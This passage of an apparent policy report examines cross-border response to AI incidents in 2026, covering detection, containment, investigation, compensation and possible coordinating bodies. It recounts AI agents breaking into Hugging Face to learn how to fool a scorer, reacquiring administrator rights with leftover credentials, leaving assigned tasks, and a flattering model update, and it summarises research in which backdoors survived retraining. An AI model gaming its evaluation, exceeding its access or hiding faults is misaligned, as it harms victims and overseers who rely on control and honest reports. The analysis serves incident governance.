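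There is no sign that any government ordered the containment. Legal demands came later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general in late August. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American, but it still took a week after the attack ended to connect the two investigations. A foreign victim without Hugging Face's expertise would probably have waited longer.

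### What the two investigations concluded

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the findings, calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. OpenAI blamed a combination of impossible test tasks, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages through which agents drew one another away from their assigned work. It also concluded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

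Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and mainly examined the week of 7 to 13 July. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The investigators also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, which they expected to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had first said that its models were after the test's solutions, but the agents had already found a way to produce the required answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their results.

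This matters for containment because nobody at OpenAI could have predicted the target from the task. The agents also did not stop once they had the answers, as a responder might have assumed they would.

OpenAI did not pay the investigators, but it could redact non-public information. The investigators say they disclosed any redactions that were important to their conclusions. Their remit excluded OpenAI's own response, so the only detailed account of OpenAI's decision to continue on 27 June is its own. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents.

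### Did the responders rely on a Chinese model?

Hugging Face wanted to reconstruct a breach of its systems from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading models through their developers' commercial services, but the safeguards blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then used its own machines to run GLM-5.2, which Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) identifies as a Chinese open-weight model. The analysis took hours instead of days, and the stolen credentials in the logs stayed on the company's systems.

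GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, helped to explain the intrusion after American models had refused. Hugging Face does not credit GLM-5.2 with detecting or stopping the attack, and it hasn't said which model its alert system used.

OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into a programme that gives vetted defenders wider access to its models. National computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) should get this kind of access before an emergency, so that they don't spend the first day proving they are legitimate defenders. They also need a capable model they can run themselves, in case the hosted model's developer has contributed to the problem.

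### Many governments against one chatbot

In the Grok case, everybody knew which system was causing the harm and which company ran it. In late December 2025, users began asking xAI's chatbot to undress people in photographs, including children. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* describes how governments responded separately. The table lists the main measures and their dates.

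| Date in 2026 | Government | Measure | Direct effect on the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India | Demands a report on compliance | None |
| 8 January | European Commission | Orders X, the platform that hosts Grok, to preserve documents | None |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia | Block Grok | Cut off ordinary access in both countries |
| 12 January | United Kingdom | The regulator Ofcom opens an investigation | None |
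| 16 January | California | The attorney general sends a cease-and-desist letter | A legal demand to stop |
| 3 February | France | Investigators search X's Paris offices | None; secured evidence |

Brazil's chief prosecutor also gave X five days to stop the images or face legal action. The European Commission later opened proceedings (OECD, *EU Investigates X's Grok AI for Generating Harmful Sexual Content Involving Minors*, 2026).

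The pressure had some effect. In mid-January xAI announced restrictions on sexualised images of real people, and Malaysia and Indonesia restored access within weeks. But part of xAI's response was to block such images only in places where they were illegal. People in countries with weak laws could still make fake images of women there, or of victims in countries with strong laws.

Of these measures, only the two national blocks cut off access to Grok directly, but they also blocked every legitimate use of it. xAI could have made a narrower change that applied worldwide. The governments were trying to get the company to do so, though its home state had not ordered it to.

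### A rapid response network

Just Security proposes a standing network of the AI safety institutes of the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, India and Canada that would also include China. Members would be bound to share what they know about any cross-border AI harm within one or two days.

Alongside the network, major economies would sign incident notification agreements, which Just Security compares to nuclear hotlines. When one regulator identified a systemic harm, its counterparts would be legally required to respond as far as their own laws allowed. The agreements could set a minimum response that every signatory can give. They would need no new treaty body and, according to Just Security, could start within months.

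The notification agreements are the more valuable half. Regulators learned about Grok from the news and acted within days, so a faster exchange of data would have told them little. They lacked power over xAI, and safety institutes can't give them that power because the institutes mostly test models and give advice. An agreement that obliged American regulators to act, even if only by sending xAI a formal request within two days, would have added pressure from the country where it mattered most.

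Just Security calls Grok an easy case because sexual images of children are not protected speech anywhere. But countries differ over fake sexual images of adults, so a minimum standard that every country accepts might leave those out.

The network would help more with incidents that are not yet public. If an institute learned that a model had broken out of a test, it could ask its counterparts to check for the same problem while the agents were still running. This would work only if national law gave the institute access to the facts.

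### One agency in charge

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a single national agency for the United States that would receive the facts about AI incidents and help contain them. The proposal uses the American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research as models.

Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the model cannot help an amateur find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened a claim would count as an incident, even if it harmed nobody. The developer would have to notify the agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency would coordinate emergency containment where appropriate, and could later investigate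 the cause and require all relevant developers to improve their security.

The definition is the best part of the proposal. Suppose OpenAI had written such a case for its test environment, claiming that agents could not use the environment to attack other systems. The alert of 27 June would have weakened that claim, and an agency would have known by 28 June, 13 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. If the reporting period had started only when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, notice would have been due on 21 July, the day the company disclosed the attack publicly anyway.

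Ortega limits the regime to models that the public can already use, so it could have helped here only if it also covered internal testing. Ortega notes that companies could in principle write such cases for internal use too. Even with early notice, officials might have agreed with OpenAI's on-call staff that the test could continue, though they would have had less reason than the company to protect its schedule.

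China's National Emergency Response Plan, revised in early 2025, lists AI safety alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. The plan sorts emergencies into four levels of severity, which help determine which tier of government takes charge. Separate rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious incident within one hour and most other network operators to report one within four hours.

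| | Ortega's proposal | China's planning |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Extreme threats from frontier models | All emergencies, AI among them |
| Trigger | An event that weakens a developer's safety argument | The severity of the emergency |
| Who leads | One specialised agency | The tier of government that matches the severity |
| Time to report | 24 hours | One to four hours for serious cyber incidents |
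| Status | A proposal | In force |

China's approach has the advantage that officials already use the same chain of command for floods and epidemics. Ortega's approach would catch warning signs earlier because it applies before an emergency. Neither is designed to help a foreign victim. An agency in Washington or Beijing could stop a model within hours, and the operators of the port in country B still might not know whether the attack was over.

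### When the usual means fail

A developer can't recall an open-weight model. *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (Axios, 2026) quotes Frank Teruel of the security company Arkose Labs, who said that leading developers can put filters in front of dangerous capabilities, but "the copies already downloaded never will" have them. Platforms such as Hugging Face can remove the model's download page, which slows new users but doesn't affect existing copies. Containment then depends on finding the machines that run the harmful copies, and on victims closing the flaws that the agents exploit. Blocking every use of the model would also take it away from defenders such as Hugging Face, which itself used GLM-5.2.

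When an AI system has copies running in several countries, responders need to shut them all down at about the same time, because any copy left running may move or start new ones. Suppose there are copies in five countries, and each country independently has a 90% chance of acting within the hour. The chance that all five do so is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%, which leaves about a 41% chance that at least one copy is still running after an hour.

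OpenAI had trouble finding everything even on its own systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found access material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator rights. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but six days later it found and stopped one more version. Several countries with separate cloud providers would find it harder to track everything down.

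If the home state refuses to help, the affected state can look for someone else who can contain the system. In the port example, the cloud provider in country C could stop the agent even if country A did nothing. France could search X's premises because X had an office in Paris. A state with a large market can threaten to exclude the company from it. When the developer, the operator and the servers are all in the uncooperative country, the affected state can only block traffic and isolate its systems, so its neighbours should receive the relevant addresses and do the same.

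The hardest case is an incident inside a government's own programme. The UK AI Security Institute set a fairly reassuring example by publishing what happened when a model it was testing affected real people and organisations. A military or intelligence agency would be much less open. It might be the only body able to stop its AI agent, whose actions would look like a deliberate operation to the country under attack.

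The agency could reduce that danger without revealing the programme. Its government could tell the affected state through an existing hotline that the activity was unintended, which addresses it came from and when it would stop. The affected state would still have to decide whether to believe the message. The nuclear accident convention of 1986 is a modest precedent. It requires states to report certain civil and military accidents, but lets them choose whether to report one involving nuclear weapons. A similar rule for AI is probably the most that military powers would accept.

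### What a coordinator can add

If an AI agent had copies on servers in five countries, a coordinator could set one time for all five to shut them down. The coordinator would first ask each national focal point to get its cloud provider ready, then confirm that all five were ready. If one country wasn't, the others could decide whether to wait. Responders would still cut off a copy at once if it were about to kill someone.

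The coordinator could also circulate technical indicators, which are traces such as server addresses, account names and leftover files that let others recognise the same agent. Hugging Face's evidence included an OpenAI server name and the storage account that the agents had used. If somebody had sent such traces to every major developer on 16 July and asked whether the agents were theirs, OpenAI might have found its agents before they took control of its cloud machine on 19 July. The Traffic Light Protocol would let the coordinator share these traces without publishing the victim's name.

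A victim that doesn't know whom to ask, or has no relations with the country concerned, would send its request for help through the coordinator. A useful request would state which server or account to suspend, what evidence links it to the harm and how long the suspension should last. The recipient would reply within an hour or two, with reasons if it refused. National law should protect a cloud provider that suspends a customer in good faith for, say, 24 hours, because otherwise its lawyers will advise it to wait for a court order.

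The international coordinator would not have the power to shut down AI systems itself. Companies own the servers and models, and the authority to give them orders comes from national law. States are unlikely to let an international body shut down a service that their hospitals and banks use, particularly if the evidence comes from a rival state. Keeping the passwords for the world's AI systems in one place would also create a very attractive target for criminals, and perhaps for the AI agents the coordinator was supposed to stop.

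In the port case, the coordinator might need only one phone call to give country C's focal point the server's address and the port's evidence. An engineer at the cloud provider could then suspend the server before the agent reached another port.

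## Who repairs the damage, investigates and helps countries that cannot cope?

Suspending the server stops the agent, but country B's port still has several thousand wrong bookings and a cargo of spoiled medicine. The model behind the agent may again use a password it finds, this time while working for another customer. Developers whose models behave the same way have not been told about the problem. The victim still needs compensation, the model needs correcting, and everyone who runs a similar model needs to be told.

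Hoefer reports that in October 2026 the White House's AI task force told developers to quickly remedy any harm from their models. A developer can quickly fix its own model, but it can't rebuild a foreign port's schedule, and no port should give a developer the passwords needed to do so.

### Who pays the victim

Victims usually restore their own systems because they know them best and hold the backups. They find it much harder to get someone else to pay when the harm crosses a border.

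The port could sue the freight company, which ran the agent, or the developer, which made the model. Country B's courts would probably hear the case because the damage occurred there. But the defendants' money is in country A, so a judgment is worth little until a court there agrees to enforce it. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 makes enforcement easier between its members. For harm outside a contract, it covers only death, injury and damage to physical property, and only if the act that caused the harm took place in the country whose court gave the judgment. It could therefore cover the medicine, which is physical property, but not the bookings. A company in country A that ran an agent on a server in country C could argue that it did not act in country B. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it.

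A new EU directive makes the makers of software, including AI, liable to individuals for defects even without negligence. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Companies can't claim under it, so the port would get nothing. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists liability and redress among ten gaps in AI safety and security.

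States have occasionally paid each other directly for damage. When a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, a space treaty made the launching state liable regardless of fault. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and received 3 million. No such treaty exists for AI, and the United States, which has most of the leading developers, has little reason to want one.

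Insurance is more realistic. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for the leading developers, which would enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents. Each company could lose money through the others' mistakes, so it would have good reason to question them closely. A foreign victim would benefit most if the insurer settled small, clear claims without waiting for a court.

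### Why a model is harder to correct than software

Only the developer can correct a model that it hosts, because it has the weights, the training data and the computers to retrain it. Country B's experts could study the agent but could not change it. If the model were open-weight, they could retrain their own copy, but everyone else's copies would stay the same.

A developer can't correct a model with a patch, as it could with ordinary software, and has to choose among cruder measures. The times below for these measures are rough estimates.

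| Measure | Time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions, such as no access to old shared files | Hours | Protects against one company's agents only |
| A filter that blocks suspicious logins | Days | Misses unusual cases and blocks some legitimate work |
| Return to an earlier version | Hours to days | The earlier version may have the same fault |
| Retraining | Weeks or more | The fault may survive in situations nobody tested |
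| Withdrawal | Hours to days | Every other customer loses the model too |

Combining a quick measure with a slow one usually makes sense. The freight company can close off the old files tonight, while the developer works on the tendency itself. Closing off the files is the only part of the correction that doesn't depend on the developer.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and encourage bad ideas. OpenAI restored the earlier version within days, which was easy because it hosted the model and still had a better version. The update had passed OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured flattery, and the company had released it although some of its expert testers felt that something was off.

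Retraining can also make a fault harder to see. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to misbehave whenever a certain trigger appeared, then tried to train the behaviour away. The behaviour persisted in the larger models, and one method taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made them look safer than they were. The researchers planted this fault on purpose, but an ordinary model could develop a milder version of the problem. If a developer uses hundreds of exercises to train a model not to use stolen passwords, the model may learn to recognise the exercises and still use a password it finds in real use.

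### How anyone can tell that the fix worked

Suppose the agent misuses a password in one job out of 1,000. The developer retrains the model, runs 100 test jobs and sees no misuse. An unchanged model would pass that test about 90% of the time (0.999 to the hundredth power), so the result is almost no evidence that the retraining worked. The developer would need about 3,000 clean runs to cut that chance to 5%.

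A correction is much easier to check when the fault is common. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, Claude Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, 13 clean runs after a correction would be as convincing as the 3,000 for a rarer fault.

Both figures hold only if the test runs are independent and resemble real work, and a developer under pressure may not check this closely. An outside tester should therefore keep some tests secret, so that nobody can train the model on them, and vary the situation, for example by using a different port or an access key instead of a password. The tester also has to check that the agent can still log in where it is allowed to, since a model that refuses every login would be safe but useless. Some faults will show up only after release, so the developer has to keep monitoring the model.

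AI safety institutes are the obvious outside testers, but they need access. The British committee's ten gaps also include the lack of statutory powers to access models and the lack of independent verification of safety claims. California's SB 53 could be a useful compromise. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes how the law lets developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. For a correction, the developer would report what it changed and how it tested the change, and an institute would repeat a sample of the tests. Without such an arrangement, an affected state can test the model only as an ordinary customer.

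### GovAI's seven recommendations

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara's September 2026 policy brief for the research organisation GovAI, argues that current rules in the EU and the American states fail both to bring incidents to light and to ensure that anyone learns from them. The public found out about the recent cases only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators. The Hugging Face incident fell below California's threshold. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry.

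The table lists the brief's recommendations and matches each with a 2026 case that it might have changed.

| Recommendation | Where it might have helped |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | The failed attempts on an Australian health institute |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Most of the 2026 incidents |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | Hugging Face, where the outside investigation was voluntary and did not cover OpenAI's response |
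| Make it easier to tell whose agent was responsible | Hugging Face, which first announced the attack without knowing |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | The visa applications, which Anthropic found months later |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | The 29 days before OpenAI told Australia |
| Require plans to fix failures, follow them up and share the lessons | The same testing problems at several of Irregular's clients |

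Preserving data should come first, because an investigator can do very little without it. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, finds that California, New York and Illinois require an incident report but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, but the logs may already be deleted by the time the auditor arrives. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Congress has not settled who should investigate AI incidents or how long an investigation should take.

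The EU asks for more than the states do. Under its Code of Practice, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises it, a developer must report the root cause of a serious incident and what it has done to fix the problem, but the developer carries out the investigation itself.

The last recommendation may be the hardest to carry out well. The same institute describes an agreement among leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about exploitable flaws, threats involving unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could do large-scale harm. It is unclear how the companies use the agreement in practice. It is meant to manage risks to national security and public safety, so it might not cover a fault that only ruined a cargo.

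Sending every developer the full incident report wouldn't solve this, because the report could be too broad to act on. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) sees this danger when sharing is confused with reporting. A regulator needs to know who lost what, while another developer needs one sentence, "agents look for passwords in old shared files", and a test that reproduces the behaviour.

### Cost, secrets and lawsuits

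Few people are qualified to carry out independent investigations, and many of them also do business with developers. Irregular, whose exercise led Gemini into three companies' systems, sells audits and safety tests, and three of its staff helped to write a paper that ranks auditing protocols among the top ten priorities for AI security. Gekker and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest and had independent reviewers check the paper for its effects, but the overlap shows how small the field is. A government could limit the cost by investigating only serious cases, as GovAI proposes, and could keep a small permanent team. Paying for this should not be a great burden on the companies concerned, since the American state laws already reserve some of their duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

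Developers also worry about trade secrets, and a detailed account of a break-in could help the next attacker. Keeping reports confidential addresses much of both concerns. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before they pass a report on. Investigators also need the incident logs far more often than they need the model's weights. These points are less reassuring when the investigators are foreign. An American company would strongly resist sharing its training methods with a team that included officials from a rival AI power, and the US government would probably support the company.

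The danger of lawsuits is the most serious objection because it affects what people write down. If an engineer's honest account could cost the company a lot of money, lawyers will advise the engineer to keep it short. American aviation partly addresses this problem. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator, and the reporting system is run by NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which compares nine safety-critical industries, likewise treats whether a regulator or another agency runs a reporting system as a factor in how it works.

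A safe harbour for AI should protect companies that disclose incidents from fines, but victims should still be able to claim their losses. Otherwise, victims would bear the cost of encouraging developers to disclose. The safe harbour should also exclude companies that ignored an earlier warning about the same fault. Nobody knows yet how developers would use such a rule, so it should start as a pilot.

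### How countries investigate an air accident together

Aviation has had rules for investigations across borders since 1951. They are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that founded the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency.

The country where an air accident happened leads the investigation. It may delegate all or part of the work, as Ukraine did to the Netherlands after a missile destroyed flight MH17 in 2014. The countries where the aircraft was registered and built, and where its operator and designer are based, may each send a representative with advisers. A country that provides information, facilities or experts at the investigators' request may send one too. These representatives can examine the wreckage, see all relevant evidence and comment on the draft report. A country whose citizens died can send an expert, who has fewer rights.

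Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability, which police and courts can do separately. Investigators avoid assigning blame because a mechanic who expects to go to prison for forgetting to tighten a bolt won't tell them about it.

The rule held up in a difficult case. When an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people, Ethiopia led the investigation, even though it is a fairly poor country and the case involved one of America's largest companies. French investigators read the flight recorders because Ethiopia lacked the equipment, and the American safety board took part because Boeing is American. The American board publicly complained that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the pilots' performance.

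Applied to the port, the roles would look like this:

| Role in aviation | Country in the port case | Part in the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| State where the accident happened | B, the port's country | Leads, or delegates |
| State of the operator | A, because of the freight company | Sends a representative, with the company as adviser |
| State of design and manufacture | A, because of the developer | Sends a representative, with the developer as adviser |
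| State that provides information | C, because of the cloud provider | Can join when investigators ask for the server's logs |

The biggest difference is where the evidence is. An aircraft's wreckage usually lies in the country that leads the investigation, while country B has only a scrambled database and a login record. The useful logs are in countries A and C. An AI version of Annex 13 would have to oblige those countries to freeze the logs as soon as country B asks and provide copies within days. The contacts under the Budapest Convention can already get data preserved, but only for a criminal investigation.

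Country B might also prefer to delegate the technical work. Country A's AI safety institute would probably know the model best, but its government may want to protect the company. An institute in a fourth country would be slower but more credible.

Annex 13 mostly assumes that an accident happens in one place. If the agent had scrambled bookings in eight countries, all eight could claim to lead the investigation. Countries could agree in advance that the one with the worst damage leads and the others send representatives. Aviation investigators send a preliminary report within 30 days of an accident, but OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare breach, so for AI the 30 days should start when the incident is discovered.

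Aviation's method of following up safety recommendations could be applied to AI with hardly any change. A country that receives a recommendation must reply within 90 days and say what it has done, what it is considering, or why it will do nothing. A similar rule for AI developers would add a deadline to GovAI's last recommendation.

### How prepared are countries?

A country can lead an investigation only if it has people who can carry it out. The broadest recent comparison of countries is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which covers 24 of them. It comes from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Chinese researchers wrote most of it, and one of its three leaders was a Cambridge academic.

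The researchers looked for public evidence of 130 facts about each country and answered yes or no for each. They counted laws and institutions that existed on 31 August 2026, and actions since January 2024. Six of the facts concern emergency response:

- a plan that covers AI
- coordination between agencies
- exercises with AI scenarios
- a response to a real AI incident
- a review or improvements afterwards
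- a record that somebody restored the system or verified the correction

The answers place a country in one of five tiers for each subject. The top two tiers count as "relatively stable arrangements". The comparison gives no overall score or ranking.

| Subject | Share of countries with relatively stable arrangements | Out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of AI risks | About two-thirds | About 16 |
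| Emergency response, recovery and review | Around 40% | About 10 |
| Cross-border warnings, case sharing and joint exercises | Under 30% | 7 at most |
| Incident reporting and sharing of near misses | Around a quarter | About 6 |

Countries are therefore better at monitoring for incidents than at responding to them. The figure for emergency response may overstate their readiness, because a country can reach the second tier if it has a plan and a coordination arrangement and has handled one incident, even if it has never held an exercise or reviewed what went wrong. The number of countries with a plan, exercises and reviews could be well below ten.

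Other features of the method make countries look worse. The researchers answered "no" when they found no public evidence, and they did not count general cybersecurity rules that leave out AI. A country with an excellent CSIRT would do badly if its officials disclosed little about it.

Wealth only partly explains how well prepared countries are. The 13 high-income countries, among them Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, were better prepared overall. The eight upper-middle-income countries, which include Brazil, China and South Africa, had made progress in monitoring and response. The poorest group, Egypt, Ethiopia and India, was about as well prepared overall as the middle one. But three countries are far too few to represent the poorer half of the world, and countries were chosen partly for how much information was available, so the real gap between rich and poor countries is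 probably wider.

Australia belongs to the high-income group. Less than two weeks after the researchers stopped collecting data, OpenAI's email lay unread for a day and a half, and none of the six facts would have predicted the delay. Sending a surprise message to the right inbox on a Friday night would be an easy additional test.

### Help for a country that cannot cope

A country with no AI specialists needs different help at each stage of an incident. In the first hours it needs someone who can read an agent's traces and work out which company to call. Over the following days it may need engineers to rebuild systems and a capable model it can run on its own machines to analyse the logs. After that it needs lawyers who know how to request evidence from other countries, money for repairs, and an outside team to lead or support the investigation.

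The developer should supply some of this help, since its staff know the model and its product caused the incident. It shouldn't be the only source, because the affected country would then depend on the company it is investigating. CSIRTs in neighbouring countries can help to restore systems, and foreign AI safety institutes can reproduce the fault. Security companies can do both if somebody pays them.

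Nobody had arranged help for Costa Rica before criminals crippled its finance ministry in April 2022 and its public health service soon afterwards. The president declared a national emergency, and several governments and companies offered help. But a $25 million American package to strengthen the country's defences came almost a year later, so it could only protect against future attacks.

Two existing schemes are quicker because states settle the details in advance. Under a 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, a country can ask the International Atomic Energy Agency for assistance, and other states register the teams and equipment they could send. The EU keeps private companies on standby in a cybersecurity reserve, which ENISA manages and some non-EU countries can also use. A register for AI incidents could list people who can analyse agents' logs, institutes willing to test a corrected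 model, and the languages each works in.

Countries will rely less on such help if they practise. The World Internet Conference recommends cheap public tools in local languages, regional training, long-term technical support and joint exercises. It cites Polaris II, an April 2026 exercise in which the World Health Organization had several countries practise responding to a major disease outbreak. Long-term support may matter most, because a team that attends one workshop and then goes a long time without a real case will have forgotten most of what it learned.

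### Where an international body would help

Assistance and investigation would gain the most from an international body. A country in trouble could make one request instead of twenty, and small states could take part in investigations they could not run themselves. The International Civil Aviation Organization is a reasonable model. It normally leaves investigations to states, but maintains the common rules and audits whether countries can follow them. An AI body could do the same, and could also name a lead country when several affected countries can't agree on one.

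It could also pass on lessons by keeping a shared collection of tests for known faults. A developer in Seoul could then check its model for a fault first noticed in São Paulo. Access would have to be restricted, because attackers could use some of the tests as instructions, and developers could train their models to pass the tests.

The developer would still be responsible for correcting the model, under its home state's supervision. A treaty like the one for satellites could greatly improve compensation, but states with large AI industries would have to volunteer to pay. Until they do, the port's best chance of compensation is the freight company's insurance.

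## Which international body could coordinate, and with what powers?

No international body is responsible for AI incidents today. A coordinating body would have to relay warnings, compare reports from different countries, time shutdowns that involve several countries, and find help for countries that cannot cope. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission called for shared reporting of serious incidents in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement on the Finnish president's website. They did not say who should receive the reports.

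The table lists five options in order of power. The starting dates are rough estimates that assume governments want the arrangement to work.

| Option | Stages it would serve | Soonest start | Who proposes it | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact list | Notification, escalation, requests for containment | Months | The US and China, for each other only | Any duty to act on a call |
| Shared reporting format | Notification, learning, detection of patterns | Now, for willing countries | The OECD; Singapore wants a pilot | Speed, and a secure place for confidential reports |
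| Network of AI safety institutes | Assessment, investigation, testing of corrections | About a year | Chatham House; Just Security, with China added | Night staff, legal powers, most of the world's countries |
| Protocols at a UN office or the Financial Stability Board | Escalation, convening, assistance | One to two years | Chatham House | Engineers (the UN office); a role outside finance (the Board) |
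| New agency | Escalation, investigation, checks on corrections | Several years | The signatories of the September Call, as something to explore | American and Chinese consent |

### A list of people to call

On 26 December 2004 a huge earthquake off Sumatra sent waves across the Indian Ocean that killed about 230,000 people. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii issued its first bulletin 15 minutes after the earthquake. But the centre served the Pacific, and its staff had no official contacts for tsunami warnings in most of the countries in the waves' path. The centre also underestimated the earthquake at first. Contacts could not have saved most of the victims in Indonesia, where the first waves arrived within half an hour, but they might have helped in Sri Lanka, which had about two hours.

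A contact list for AI incidents would be easy to set up. The UN could add an AI contact for each country to its cyber directory, and developers and cloud providers could register emergency numbers. The port in country B could then ask country C to have the server suspended, but country C would not have to agree. Each country should therefore state in advance what its contact can do within an hour, including whether that person may ask a cloud provider to suspend a customer.

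### A form that every country can read

A coordinator may not recognise the same failure if three countries describe it in three different ways. The OECD's common framework addresses this with 29 reporting items. Countries can use it without joining anything or changing their laws on what companies must report, and it becomes more useful as more of them adopt it.

The OECD framework is better suited to learning from incidents than to handling emergencies. Its 29 items help others compare an event with similar ones later, but a duty officer in an emergency needs a much shorter message. Countries would also have to choose a secure place for confidential reports, since the OECD's own monitor works from published news.

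The OECD framework for incidents is easy to confuse with the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative. CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness* notes that the ministers reaffirmed their support for the Hiroshima framework. Developers use that framework to voluntarily describe how they manage risks in general, so a port could not use it to find out what had gone wrong on a particular night.

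### Bodies that already exist

The network of AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with nine countries and the EU as founding members, including the United States but not China. Chatham House considers the network the most viable future home for rapid-response teams, which would help diagnose an incident, keep it from escalating and coordinate the response. Some institutes have agreements with developers that give them access other public bodies lack. Chatham House would start with allied countries that already trust one another with intelligence, such as G7 members.

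The network would be good at finding out why a model misbehaved and whether a correction worked. It is less suited to the first hours of an incident, because the institutes mostly employ researchers and can't give orders to companies. In late 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which doesn't suggest that they see emergency response as its role. Recent cooperation between members' governments and other countries also leaves incidents out. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out plans for the UK AI Security Institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, to share good practice on security and testing, but it doesn't cover incident reporting and creates no legal obligations.

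Starting with allies is realistic but leaves out many victims. If country B were not an ally, the port would get help only if a member chose to offer it. Just Security's proposed network would reach further by including China, but its members would probably share less with one another.

Chatham House also suggests using organisations that can adopt crisis protocols without a treaty. One is the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents. Almost every country belongs to the UN, including small ones that alliances would leave out. But the office is a policy body that opened in 2025 and has no engineers on call. It could keep the contact list, match requests for help with offers, and convene governments if the institutes provided its technical advice.

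The other is the Financial Stability Board, through which finance ministries, central banks and regulators of the largest economies, including the United States and China, have coordinated since the financial crisis. It has crisis arrangements that it could extend to AI failures in finance, and in 2025 it published a common format for reporting operational incidents at financial firms. If faulty trading agents started a panic on several stock exchanges, the Board would be the obvious place to coordinate, but it could not help with an incident at a port or a hospital.

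### A new agency

The Call asks UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Verification would distinguish such a body from the other options, because its inspectors could check whether a developer had corrected its model, or whether a government's account of an incident was true, without relying on the developer or the government.

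That is also why the main AI powers might refuse. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), argues that China cannot accept verification if outsiders would need access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry through international agreements when it can regulate at home if it chooses. The paper appeared in March 2026, before that summer's break-ins. Both countries have since become more willing to discuss incidents, but neither has offered to admit inspectors.

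The proposed trigger also fits incidents poorly. Capability thresholds depend on how powerful a model is, but the port needs help because an agent has done damage, which a fairly ordinary model could do. If states create the institution, they should also let it convene them after a serious incident.

A new agency would take years to set up. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into being in July 1957, more than three years after US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953.

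### What governments agreed in autumn 2026

| Date | Text or meeting | Who | On incidents | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 countries and the European Commission | Governments should share reports of serious safety incidents | No |
| 28 October | Online leaders' meeting | 22 countries and the European Commission | Singapore proposes a voluntary pilot | No |
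| 9 November | Paris declaration | Nine countries and nine companies | Signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning | No |

Signatories of the Call included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. France, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and China were not on the original list. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signed after his office learned of the Medicare breach but before the public did.

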